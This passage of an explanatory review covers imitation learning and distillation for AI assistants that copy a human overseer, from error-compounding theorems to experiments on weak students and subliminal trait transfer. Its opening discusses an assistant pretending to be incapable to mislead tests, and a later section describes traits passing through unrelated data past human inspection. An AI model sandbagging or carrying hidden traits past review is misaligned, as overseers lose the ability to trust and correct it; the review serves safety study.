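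All four tests are harder to interpret when the assistant is strong, because it could pretend to be incapable or give the answers of a model that had made an honest mistake. Developers can check whether the assistant is pretending to be incapable by training it briefly on the task. If a few examples bring out a skill that should take thousands to learn, the assistant already had it.

The developers should also run the tests before trying to fix the problem. The usual fix is to add the failure to the training data with the right answer attached. As Gillen points out, this removes the bad behaviour without showing whether its cause is gone too. The retrained assistant will check with the client about Anna, so the developers will have lost their best evidence of why it failed to do so before.

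## Theorems on how imitation errors grow

An assistant that runs a client's affairs takes many actions in a row, and each one changes what it sees next. If it misses one odd message about Anna, it may spend the rest of the day rearranging a trip that nobody wanted to move. Since 2010, researchers in learning theory have proved limits on how much worse a copy can perform than the person it imitates when errors build up this way. These limits depend heavily on whether the copy can represent that person's behavior.

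### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a job takes T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of steps on which the copy would act differently from the overseer in situations she gets into herself. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the copy's expected total penalty is at most T²ε higher than hers. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10.

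The figure is so high because ε is an average over steps, and all the errors may fall at the start. A copy that goes wrong on the first step of 10% of 100-step jobs, and nowhere else, has ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001. Its recordings contain only situations that the overseer got into, so after a wrong first step it has no example of how to recover and may lose a point on all 100 steps. Its average loss would then be 10 points per job. If the errors were spread evenly over the job, the loss would be about half as large but would still grow roughly with the square of the job's length.

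Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The overseer records how she does some jobs, and the developers train a copy on these records. The copy then does some jobs itself, and the overseer writes down what she would have done in each situation it got into. The developers add her answers to the data, train a new copy on all of it, and repeat the process.

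If the copy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the overseer takes over straight afterwards. To see why, imagine that the copy does the first few steps and the overseer does the rest. Handing over one step later adds at most u, and only if the copy errs on that step, so it adds at most uε on average. Moving the handover from the start of the job to the end takes T such changes. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

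A typo in a draft has a u of about 1 because she can correct it at once. If the assistant sends a diary to a stranger, nobody can take it back, so u could be as high as 100, which brings the bound back to 10. Interactive correction therefore improves the guarantee least for the most serious mistakes, those that can't be undone.

DAgger can't make up for a weak model either. The ε in its guarantee is the error rate of the best copy the model can represent, and more labelling won't lower it. If a weak assistant errs on 10% of steps at best in a 100-step task, the bound is 10 even when every mistake is easy to fix. The T²ε bound would be 1,000, which is useless because the total loss on that task can't exceed 100.

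Robots do drift in this way. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) studies robots that commit to several moves at a time, and finds that situations where an error in their actions clearly dies away are uncommon. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly instead of expecting ordinary imitation to produce it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies Ross and Bagnell's remedy to language-model agents.

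### Fitting whole jobs

For years, the gap between T² and T was the standard argument for interactive labelling. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap came from how earlier work had analysed ordinary imitation. The paper studied training with the *log loss*, which rewards a model for giving the recorded actions a high probability and is also used to train language models to predict text.

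Let Π be the set of policies that the assistant can represent, |Π| their number, n the number of recorded jobs, and R the most that a whole job can be worth. If the overseer always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in the bound directly. But if the imitator can lose a point at every step, R equals T, so the points lost grow in proportion to T. If the logarithm divided by n is 0.001 and we ignore the constants, the older analysis gives a loss of 10 points for a job of 100 steps, while the new one gives 0.1 without any interactive labelling. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can do better.

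The proof compares whole jobs instead of single steps. The assistant and the overseer face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a job is the same whichever of them is acting. Log loss keeps this chance low because the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole recording. The older theorem is still true, and a copy that goes wrong on the first step of 10% of jobs still loses 10 points on average. But training with log loss on enough recordings is unlikely to produce that copy.

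The result has several conditions:

- The assistant must use the same network at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each one, log |Π| itself grows with T, the T² comes back, and interactive labelling can help again.
- If the overseer's choices vary at random, the cost falls with the square root of n instead of with n. When every step counts, the assistant may then need on the order of T² recordings.
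- The actions must be discrete, like words. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss fails for continuous actions such as steering angles, even with a perfectly consistent demonstrator.
- The overseer's own policy must be in Π. This is *realizability*, and a weak assistant violates it.

Only the first of the proof's two parts needs realizability. Foster and colleagues measure the difference between the assistant and the overseer with the *squared Hellinger distance*, which adds up (√p − √q)² over every way a job could go, where p and q are the probabilities that each of them gives it. The distance is 0 if they behave identically and 2 if they never do a job the same way. The first part shows that this distance is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n after training. Without realizability, some distance remains however many recordings there are. The second part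 shows that the extra cost is at most 4R times the distance, and it holds for any assistant, however weak.

### When the assistant cannot represent the overseer

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, took up the case that a weak assistant falls into. They looked for guarantees of the form

distance after training ≤ C × distance of the best available assistant + an error that shrinks with more data

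The assistant's ability sets the distance on the right, and the training method sets C. With log loss, C grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, and it can be infinite if the assistant gives zero probability to something the overseer does.

An example shows how the length of a reply causes the damage. Suppose the overseer has exactly one reply to each request, and training must select one of two assistants. The first gives her reply on 99.9% of requests, but on the rest it gives each word of her reply a probability of only 1%. The second gives her reply 1.8% of the time on every request. With enough recordings to include the rare requests, the average log losses are as follows.

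| | Matches her reply | Log loss, 100-word replies | Log loss, 1,000-word replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 99.9% of the time | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| Second assistant | 1.8% of the time | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When replies are short, training picks the assistant that is almost always right over the one that is almost always wrong. Long replies reverse this choice, because each of the first assistant's rare failures adds 4,605 nats to its loss.

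Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the recordings contain enough information to avoid this. The *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics, replaces the logarithm with a function with upper and lower limits, so no single recording can outweigh all the others. It keeps C constant however long the job is. But it has to compare each candidate with its strongest alternative over entire sequences, which is impractical for large models. Two other methods need less computation. One mixes the teacher's probabilities into the loss, and the other chooses among several models trained on separate parts of the data. Both remove other weaknesses of log loss but leave C roughly proportional to T.

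Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same limit in the worst case. (That worst case is extreme, since the best available assistant in it is only 2⁻ᵀ away from the teacher. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can guarantee and doesn't predict what typical training will do.)

More computation can reduce C, within limits. For a simple family of text models, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of T. The proof assumes that learning parities with noise, a problem used in cryptography, is hard. It leaves open whether a fast algorithm could make C grow at a rate like √T. When the vocabulary has only two words, they found that learning the text in blocks of K words reduces C to about T/K, but the running time rises very steeply with K. For a text of 1,000 words, blocks of ten reduce C from about 1,000 to about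 100.

Interactive labelling can also fail when students are weak. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) proved in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that common versions of it can settle on a bad student even when a nearly perfect one is available. For example, one candidate assistant might often double-book the client, while another almost never does but is very bad at fixing a double booking. If training starts with the first, the overseer will label many double bookings. The second candidate does badly on those, so training keeps the first, which then produces more double bookings.

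Their solution gives a situation less weight when the candidate would rarely have reached it, and caps how much any one job can count against a candidate. This gives the best possible guarantee in the case that Liu and colleagues studied.

Liu and colleagues also compared two kinds of feedback, in which the teacher reveals either the probability of every action it might have taken or only the probability of the action the student took. The narrower kind can require more jobs, by a factor of up to roughly the number of possible actions, because the student may never try the action that the teacher prefers. An overseer who only rates an assistant's proposals gives similarly narrow feedback. When the teacher does the jobs itself, the narrower kind no longer requires these extra jobs, as long as no student does anything that the teacher would almost never do.

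### An overseer who makes slips

Human overseers get tired and click the wrong date. The aim is then to match what the overseer would do on a good day, and ordinary recordings become a poor way to learn it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a teacher who does something random with probability η at each step. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed to match the teacher without its slips grows by a factor of about

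(1 − η)^−(T+2)

For a job of 100 steps, this is about 3 if the overseer slips 1% of the time and about 46,000 if she slips 10% of the time. At the 10% rate, few recordings reach the later steps without a slip, so the recordings contain little evidence of how she handles the end of a job that has gone well.

If she instead labels situations that the assistant reaches, the number of labelled jobs needed grows only with a power of T, because the assistant can get to the end of the job without her slips and she can label each step along the way many times. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small model that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each step, and after an error everything it wrote was random. Ordinary imitation and two standard interactive methods learned nothing from more than a million interactions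 with this teacher, while the new method reached perfect accuracy. Unlike the standard interactive methods, the new one has the student always take its most likely action while the teacher labels.

This advantage over ordinary imitation doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, because their result assumes the goal is to match the overseer's behavior exactly, including her slips. Sriraman and colleagues still assume realizability, and the slips also have to be random. An overseer who always forgets time zones will teach her assistant to forget them too.

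### What the overseer knows and the assistant doesn't

Suppose the client phones the overseer each morning to ask for meetings either before or after lunch, and the two requests are equally common. The assistant learns from emails and calendars, which never mention the call. Ten recorded days give it only a rough estimate of how often each request occurs. With a million days, it can accurately estimate that each occurs half the time, but it still gets half of the days wrong.

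Researchers call this the *imitation gap*, and it caused the failure of the students that had to find a corner only their teacher knew. A good assistant in this position would ask the client, but the overseer never has to ask, so the recordings contain no examples of asking. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about exploration in general. It proposes adding the designers' beliefs about how undesirable exploring is, so that the system can weigh asking against guessing.

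Giving the assistant a memory can make its mistakes harder to notice. It will learn that all of a day's meetings fall on the same side of lunch. It then picks a side at random for the first meeting, treats that booking as evidence of what the client said, and books the rest to match. On half of the days it books every meeting on the wrong side, and after the first booking its probabilities reflect no uncertainty.

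*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) adds a term for this to the classical bound. In one version, the copy's extra cost is at most

T²(cε + 2δ)

where c is a constant and δ measures how much the overseer acts on things that the assistant can't infer from what it has seen so far. More recordings reduce ε but leave δ unchanged. If the client's emails always gave away what they had said on the phone, δ would be zero. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) confirms that the bound then returns to the classical one.

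This is a separate problem from realizability. A larger model could learn to work out a client's tax from papers that it and the overseer both have, but no model, however large, can work out what the client told the overseer on the phone. Amplification can cause both problems, because a group of assistants does more thinking than its student can and may look up information that the student never sees. For language-model agents, *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) adapts the teacher to its student, much as the drone experiments did, by restricting the teacher to actions close to those it would take without the extra information.

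### An assistant that asks for help

If an assistant could tell when it didn't know what the overseer would do, it could ask her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this and proved guarantees for it. Their imitator keeps learning throughout a single run without resets, whereas earlier theorems assume that the assistant can start afresh after each job.

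It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the overseer behaves, each with a weight, and updates the weights whenever she acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps the leading hypotheses, which are those whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives.
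3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with whatever probability is left over it asks the overseer to act.

For example, one leading hypothesis might be that she books at once 90% of the time and checks with the client 10%, and another that she books at once 40% of the time and checks 60%. The imitator then books at once 40% of the time, checks with the client 10% of the time, and asks her the other 50% of the time. If all the leading hypotheses agree, it never asks her.

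Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step, |A| for the number of possible actions and w for the starting weight of the correct hypothesis. Then the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, although the questions may never stop completely.

In a toy travel agency experiment, the imitator had to learn the restaurant tastes of three fussy clients from 531,441 hypotheses. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In practice, the imitator asked the overseer for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The bound is far too loose to predict how much of an overseer's time the imitator would need.

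Step 2 protects against harm. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the overseer would be. Asking can still make rare actions somewhat more common. If the first hypothesis in the example is correct, the overseer checks 10% of the time when the imitator asks her, so the client gets a check 10% + 50% × 10% = 15% of the time overall. Asking can at most double an action's probability on any one step, but increases over many steps multiply.

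For long runs, Cohen and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem. Let p be the chance that some bad event would happen within t steps if the overseer did everything herself. If p is tiny, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the correct hypothesis stays among the leaders is at most roughly

t² · s / (log 1/p)³

where s is the bound on asking given above. An event that she would never cause is therefore one the imitator never causes. For events that are merely unlikely, the guarantee is extremely weak. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than one in 10 to the power of about 1.6 million.

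The correct hypothesis may also drop out of the leading group, with a probability of at most α/w, or 1% with these numbers. Making α ten times smaller lowers this limit to 0.1%, but makes the bound on asking a thousand times larger.

In later work on limiting reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues used this cautious imitator to fix the KL limit, which had allowed a model that always sent out the client's diary. The imitator uses the lowest estimate of how likely the overseer is to send the diary, so the limit rules that model out again if the correct hypothesis is among the leading ones. They sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". Its main drawback is that the overseer may have to keep answering questions indefinitely.

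All of this depends on the true overseer being among the assistant's hypotheses. The three researchers who proposed the original design acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but they haven't proved it. Disagreement between hypotheses reveals only the kinds of ignorance that at least one of them can represent. For example, a weak assistant may have no hypothesis detailed enough to capture that "Cancel dinner with Anna and put me on the earlier flight" is an odd request. Its hypotheses then all predict that the overseer would simply do it, so the assistant doesn't ask.

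### Average cost and rare harm

Most of these theorems limit an average penalty, but they hold however penalties are assigned, so they also cover harm. Suppose a job gets a penalty of 1 if the assistant leaks the client's diary and 0 otherwise. If the overseer never leaks it, the bound of Foster and colleagues limits the chance of a leak to 8 · log(2|Π|/δ)/n. If the logarithm is 20, which is very low for a modern network, bringing that limit down to one in a million takes recordings of 160 million jobs, far more than one person could make. Even this assumes that the assistant can represent the overseer exactly.

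Two assistants can satisfy the same bound and behave very differently. Each might depart from the overseer in one job in a thousand, one by misplacing a comma and the other by leaking the diary. Both are equally far from her, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce. The bound is also the same whether the assistant departs from her because it is less able, mistaken or pursuing something else.

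The bounds also need a limit on how bad a job can be. If one disaster does as much harm as a million ordinary mistakes, R is a million times larger, and so is the bound. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful, an assumption that makes learning by trial and error acceptable. It recommends giving AI systems in high-stakes work a designated supervisor they can ask for help.

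A theorem about recorded jobs also applies only to jobs of the same kind. In Christiano's loop, copies of the assistant spend much of their time answering questions from other copies. The overseer may never have faced such questions while being recorded, so an error rate measured on her own work doesn't apply to them. Fixing this with DAgger would require her to label the questions the copies actually ask one another, and to do so again whenever a new round of training changes what they ask.

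## Experiments in training weaker language models to copy stronger ones

Theorems bound a student's worst-case performance, but they don't predict how an ordinary student will perform. The closest controlled experiment to a weak assistant copying a person is a small language model copying a large one. Researchers can change the size of either model, repeat the training, and look up the exact probability the teacher gives to every word, none of which they can do with a human overseer.

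Most of this research aims to make models cheaper rather than safer. It usually measures how many questions the weaker model answers correctly, and only some of it measures how closely that model matches the stronger one.

### Style without substance

In early 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and several reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They took models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further, on up to 150 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of ChatGPT conversations. Users had posted most of these conversations online.

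About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators had become worse at answering factual questions. The table gives their scores on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before imitation | After copying general conversations | After copying answers to similar questions |
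|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The imitators learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the model did too 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time afterwards. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same request contained a list 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, which also matched ChatGPT. In one example, both models explained a technical point about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

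Gudibande and colleagues found that training a weaker model on more conversations with the stronger one barely helped, while starting from a larger model helped steadily. An assistant trained to imitate an overseer can acquire her tone long before it acquires her knowledge. If she judges it by reading its emails and doesn't check the facts, she will tend to trust it more than she should.

However, imitation can transfer more than style. In the same experiment, training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs of the right kind closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. More recent student models copy the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers, and they learn real skills. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics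 competition for school students, after training on 400,000 worked examples. Another distilled model of that size scored 86%.

### Learning to guess

Copying a better-informed teacher can also make a student less truthful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. A model might be trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If it already associates the film with that name, it learns to state information it has. If it has never come across the film, it learns to make up answers, even though the answer in the training data is correct.

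The training objective contains nothing to prevent this. For each token, ordinary imitation reduces

−log S(v*)

where v* is the token in the recorded answer and S(v*) is the probability the student gave it. More generally, if the teacher supplies a probability T(v) for every possible token, Piskorz and colleagues show that training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to T(v) − S(v). This depends only on how far apart the two probabilities are. The student gets the same push towards "Solo" whether or not it has any grounds for the answer.

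Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2, a Google model. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly drawn ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

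The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula predicted most of the variation in its accuracy, as a percentage:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K/D − 8.3 · U/D

Here D is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

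The damage was greater when all the examples were unknown. After fully learning a set of unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56% of the test questions it had consistently got right before the training, compared with 98% after learning a set of well-known facts instead. Either stopping the training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

An overseer who records her work can't easily avoid this problem, because she doesn't know what the assistant knows. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would, for the same reason, make things up more often. He suggested including demonstrations in which the speaker admits uncertainty or questions the request. Imitation could then teach the model how to express doubt, but he thought the model would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so.

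Later work suggests that the choice of demonstrations matters a great deal. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews an experiment in which fine-tuned models, when asked questions they couldn't answer, imitated the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in training. If those examples had all shown the overseer checking with the client, an assistant might also check when it doesn't know an answer. Developers could sort the overseer's recordings much as Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts, by sampling the assistant's answers and seeing whether any agree with hers. Where none do, she could record a second demonstration in which she asks for help. Comparing answers should work for dates and prices, but it is much harder for emails, because two good emails may have few words in common.

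### When a better teacher produces a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of how ability affects copying, *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web pages, then measured each model's average log loss on such text. A lower loss means better predictions.

A student can learn from the text, the teacher or both. Leaving out a small term that stabilises training, the objective is to reduce

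−(1 − λ) · log S(v*) − λ · Σ T(v) · log S(v)

The first part rewards the student for predicting the real next token, and the second for matching the teacher's probabilities. The second part equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant. Busbridge and colleagues set λ to 1, so their students learned only from the teacher.

They found that a formula could predict the student's final loss to within about 1%:

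L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by learning from the text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the data.

The first part of the formula is the teacher's own loss, L_T, which an unlimited student would match. The second is the loss added by the student's failure to copy the teacher. This second part shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, but it grows as the teacher improves, because both of the factors that contain L_T increase as L_T falls. A better teacher therefore lowers the first part and raises the second. The student benefits overall at first, but beyond some point it gets worse.

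This is known as the *capacity gap*. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier found that the best teacher was about two and a half times the size of its student. Busbridge and colleagues treat that as a special case. In their formula, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on loss, so training a teacher for longer can open a gap just as making it bigger can. The gap depends on how L_T compares with L₀, that is, how well the teacher has learned compared with how well the student could learn on its own.

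The student's fidelity, measured by the KL divergence between teacher and student, fell in every case as the teacher improved, even in the range where the student's own predictions were still getting better. A student can therefore become more useful while becoming less like its teacher, and developers who track only its performance won't notice the growing difference.

Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simple mathematical model in which a teacher divides limited capacity among many skills. Suppose there are four equally important skills, perfect ability in each is 1, and the squares of the teacher's abilities can add up to at most 1. A teacher that uses all its capacity on the first skill reaches 1 in that skill and 0 in the others, for a total squared error of 3. A better teacher reaches ½ in all four, for an error of 1. A student that can learn only the first skill reaches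 1 with the specialised teacher, for an error of 3, but only ½ with the better teacher, for an error of 3.25. The student does worse with the better teacher because that teacher gave up ability in the first skill to gain ability in skills the student can't learn.

Something similar may happen when models imitate people. A junior personal assistant looks up every time zone, and a weak model can copy that. A senior one may know from experience which meetings are likely to cause trouble and look up time zones only for those. Her record is better, but a model that can't recognise the risky meetings will learn only that she seldom looks anything up.

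The study also found that, with enough text or computation, student models that learned without a teacher always caught up with those that had one. This doesn't carry over to copying an overseer's judgement. The students without a teacher could learn from web pages, but the only examples of an overseer's judgement are the judgements she has made.

### Long reasoning from strong teachers

The same pattern appears when students copy written reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared short solutions with solutions containing long reasoning in which the teacher reflects on its own steps. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows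 average scores over five mathematics tests for students from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

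The smallest students did better with short solutions and a weak teacher, and the largest did much better with long solutions and a strong one. Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points, but the gaps at the two ends of the table are much bigger.

Size is probably not the whole explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already specialised in mathematics lost much less from training on long reasoning than a general model of the same size, so Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students mostly lack knowledge of the subject. They also found that training most changed the likelihood of words such as "wait" and "But", which mark a change of direction in the teacher's reasoning. A weak student can learn to write "wait" where its teacher would without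 being able to find the mistake that made the teacher stop. An overseer who reads the student's reasoning may then think it has checked its work.

The student with 3 billion parameters did better when trained on a mixture of long and short reasoning than on either kind alone, scoring 45.9 when one solution in five was long. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportions gave 45.8. So a weak assistant may learn most from an overseer who usually works in a way it can follow and only sometimes in the way she prefers.

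### Grading the student's own attempts

In all these experiments, the student trained on text it had not written. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher grades every token. The method is related to DAgger and is meant to stop early mistakes from compounding. Thinking Machines Lab compares it to having a coach mark each of a beginner's chess moves, and ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions the beginner never reaches.

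The grade for each token x is

log T(x) − log S(x)

where both models assign their probabilities after reading the student's attempt up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is log 0.1, or −2.3. Averaged over the student's attempts, the grade is minus the reverse KL divergence, so raising it brings the student's behaviour closer to the teacher's in the situations the student actually reaches.

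On-policy distillation can work very well. Qwen's developers reported that a student with 8 billion parameters scored 55% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55% to 74.4% in about 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise its student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 problems, and estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed two million examples to do the same.

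But the teacher in that second experiment was a more fully trained version of the student model, of the same size, and it had taught slightly better than a model four times as large. The result therefore shows how well a student can learn from a similar model, but gives little evidence about how well it can learn from a much more capable one.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested how similarity between the student and teacher models affects training. They trained the same student with each of two teachers that had broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens already overlapped more with its own, and the gap between the two results never closed. The overlap between the models' most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91% in successful training but hardly changed in failed training.

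The most surprising experiment began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning. Researchers then trained it to imitate its own earlier version, and it lost everything it had gained. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level as it had with the first teacher. The student had been copying how the teacher worked, and the larger teacher worked in almost the same way as the student's earlier version.

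Christiano expected early assistants to be better than people at some things and worse at others. The experiment suggests that training such an assistant to match its overseer could remove the abilities in which it surpasses her, even if she is better overall.

The mathematics of reverse KL helps to explain why very different teachers fail. According to Piskorz and colleagues, training on forward KL changes the student's score for a token in proportion to T(v) − S(v), as before. With reverse KL, the change is in proportion to

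S(v) · [KL(S‖T) − log(S(v)/T(v))]

Because of the S(v) at the front, reverse KL gives a student almost no push towards something it hardly ever does. Suppose a reply can begin in two ways, and the teacher picks one of them 90% of the time while the student picks it once in 10,000 replies. The push towards that opening is then about 0.9 with forward KL and 0.001 with reverse KL, nearly 800 times weaker. In practice the student might never try that opening, and then the teacher could not grade it. For this reason developers usually begin with ordinary imitation, and Li, Zuo and colleagues found that doing so rescued some training runs that otherwise failed.

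Starting with forward KL may lead a student of limited capacity to spread its probability too widely, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes. The later grading then has to remove the resulting bad guesses.

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse-KL grade "unhackable" because a student can get a good grade only by writing what the teacher would probably write. This is an advantage over a separate model of the teacher's approval, which the student might learn to fool. But a token can be likely and still be wrong. In the company's example, a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan has the answer zero because they melt, but the student treated it as arithmetic. The grade penalised the phrases that began the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from what came before.

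Long attempts make this worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the teacher's grades became less reliable as the student got further into an attempt, and that training first became unstable at the end of attempts. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also reports that the teacher's supervision gets worse as an attempt goes on. After a student has spent two pages on a wrong approach, the teacher has to predict how a bad solution continues, and it may never have written one like it. An overseer asked to continue a badly planned trip would have the same difficulty, although she could reply that the plan should be thrown away.

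### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up things that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data that has nothing to do with it, when both start from the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

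1. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves, for example, cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" far more often than it did before.

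Cloud and colleagues found a strong, consistent effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and a less consistent one in an open-weight model.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used a cheap form of fine-tuning called *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the strength of the addition, and the *rank*, r, limits how complicated the addition can be. In one test, the original model named a wolf in 9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Possibly, a student with enough freedom learns the patterns in the numbers directly, while a more restricted one reproduces them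 by taking on the preference that caused them. If so, limited capacity makes a student more likely to pick up its teacher's hidden traits, as long as it isn't too limited to learn anything.

The effect also depended on the instruction given before the conversation. The student that named a wolf 50% of the time did so only with the instruction used in training, which identified it as Qwen. It named a wolf at most about 13% of the time with no instruction, and at most about 20% with one that identified it as ChatGPT. Testers who used a different instruction could easily have concluded that the student had learned nothing.

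A human overseer doesn't share a starting model with her assistant, so her own demonstrations shouldn't carry traits in this way. The risk comes in later rounds of Christiano's loop, when most of the group's text comes from copies of A[n] and developers would naturally train A[n + 1] from the same starting model. If A[n] has acquired a bad habit, A[n + 1] might still pick it up after a person has removed every visible example from the training text. This weakens one of the loop's protections, the human's inspection of the assistants' work before it becomes training data.

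Experiments on favourite animals aren't enough to support a large conclusion, but they do suggest some easy precautions, such as starting each assistant from a different model, training all of its weights, and testing it with the same instructions it saw in training. Nief and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when researchers excluded from training the few tokens on which the teacher and student would have disagreed. In the loop, though, excluding every disagreement would defeat the purpose, because the disagreements are where the new assistant has something to learn.

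### Whether caution survives

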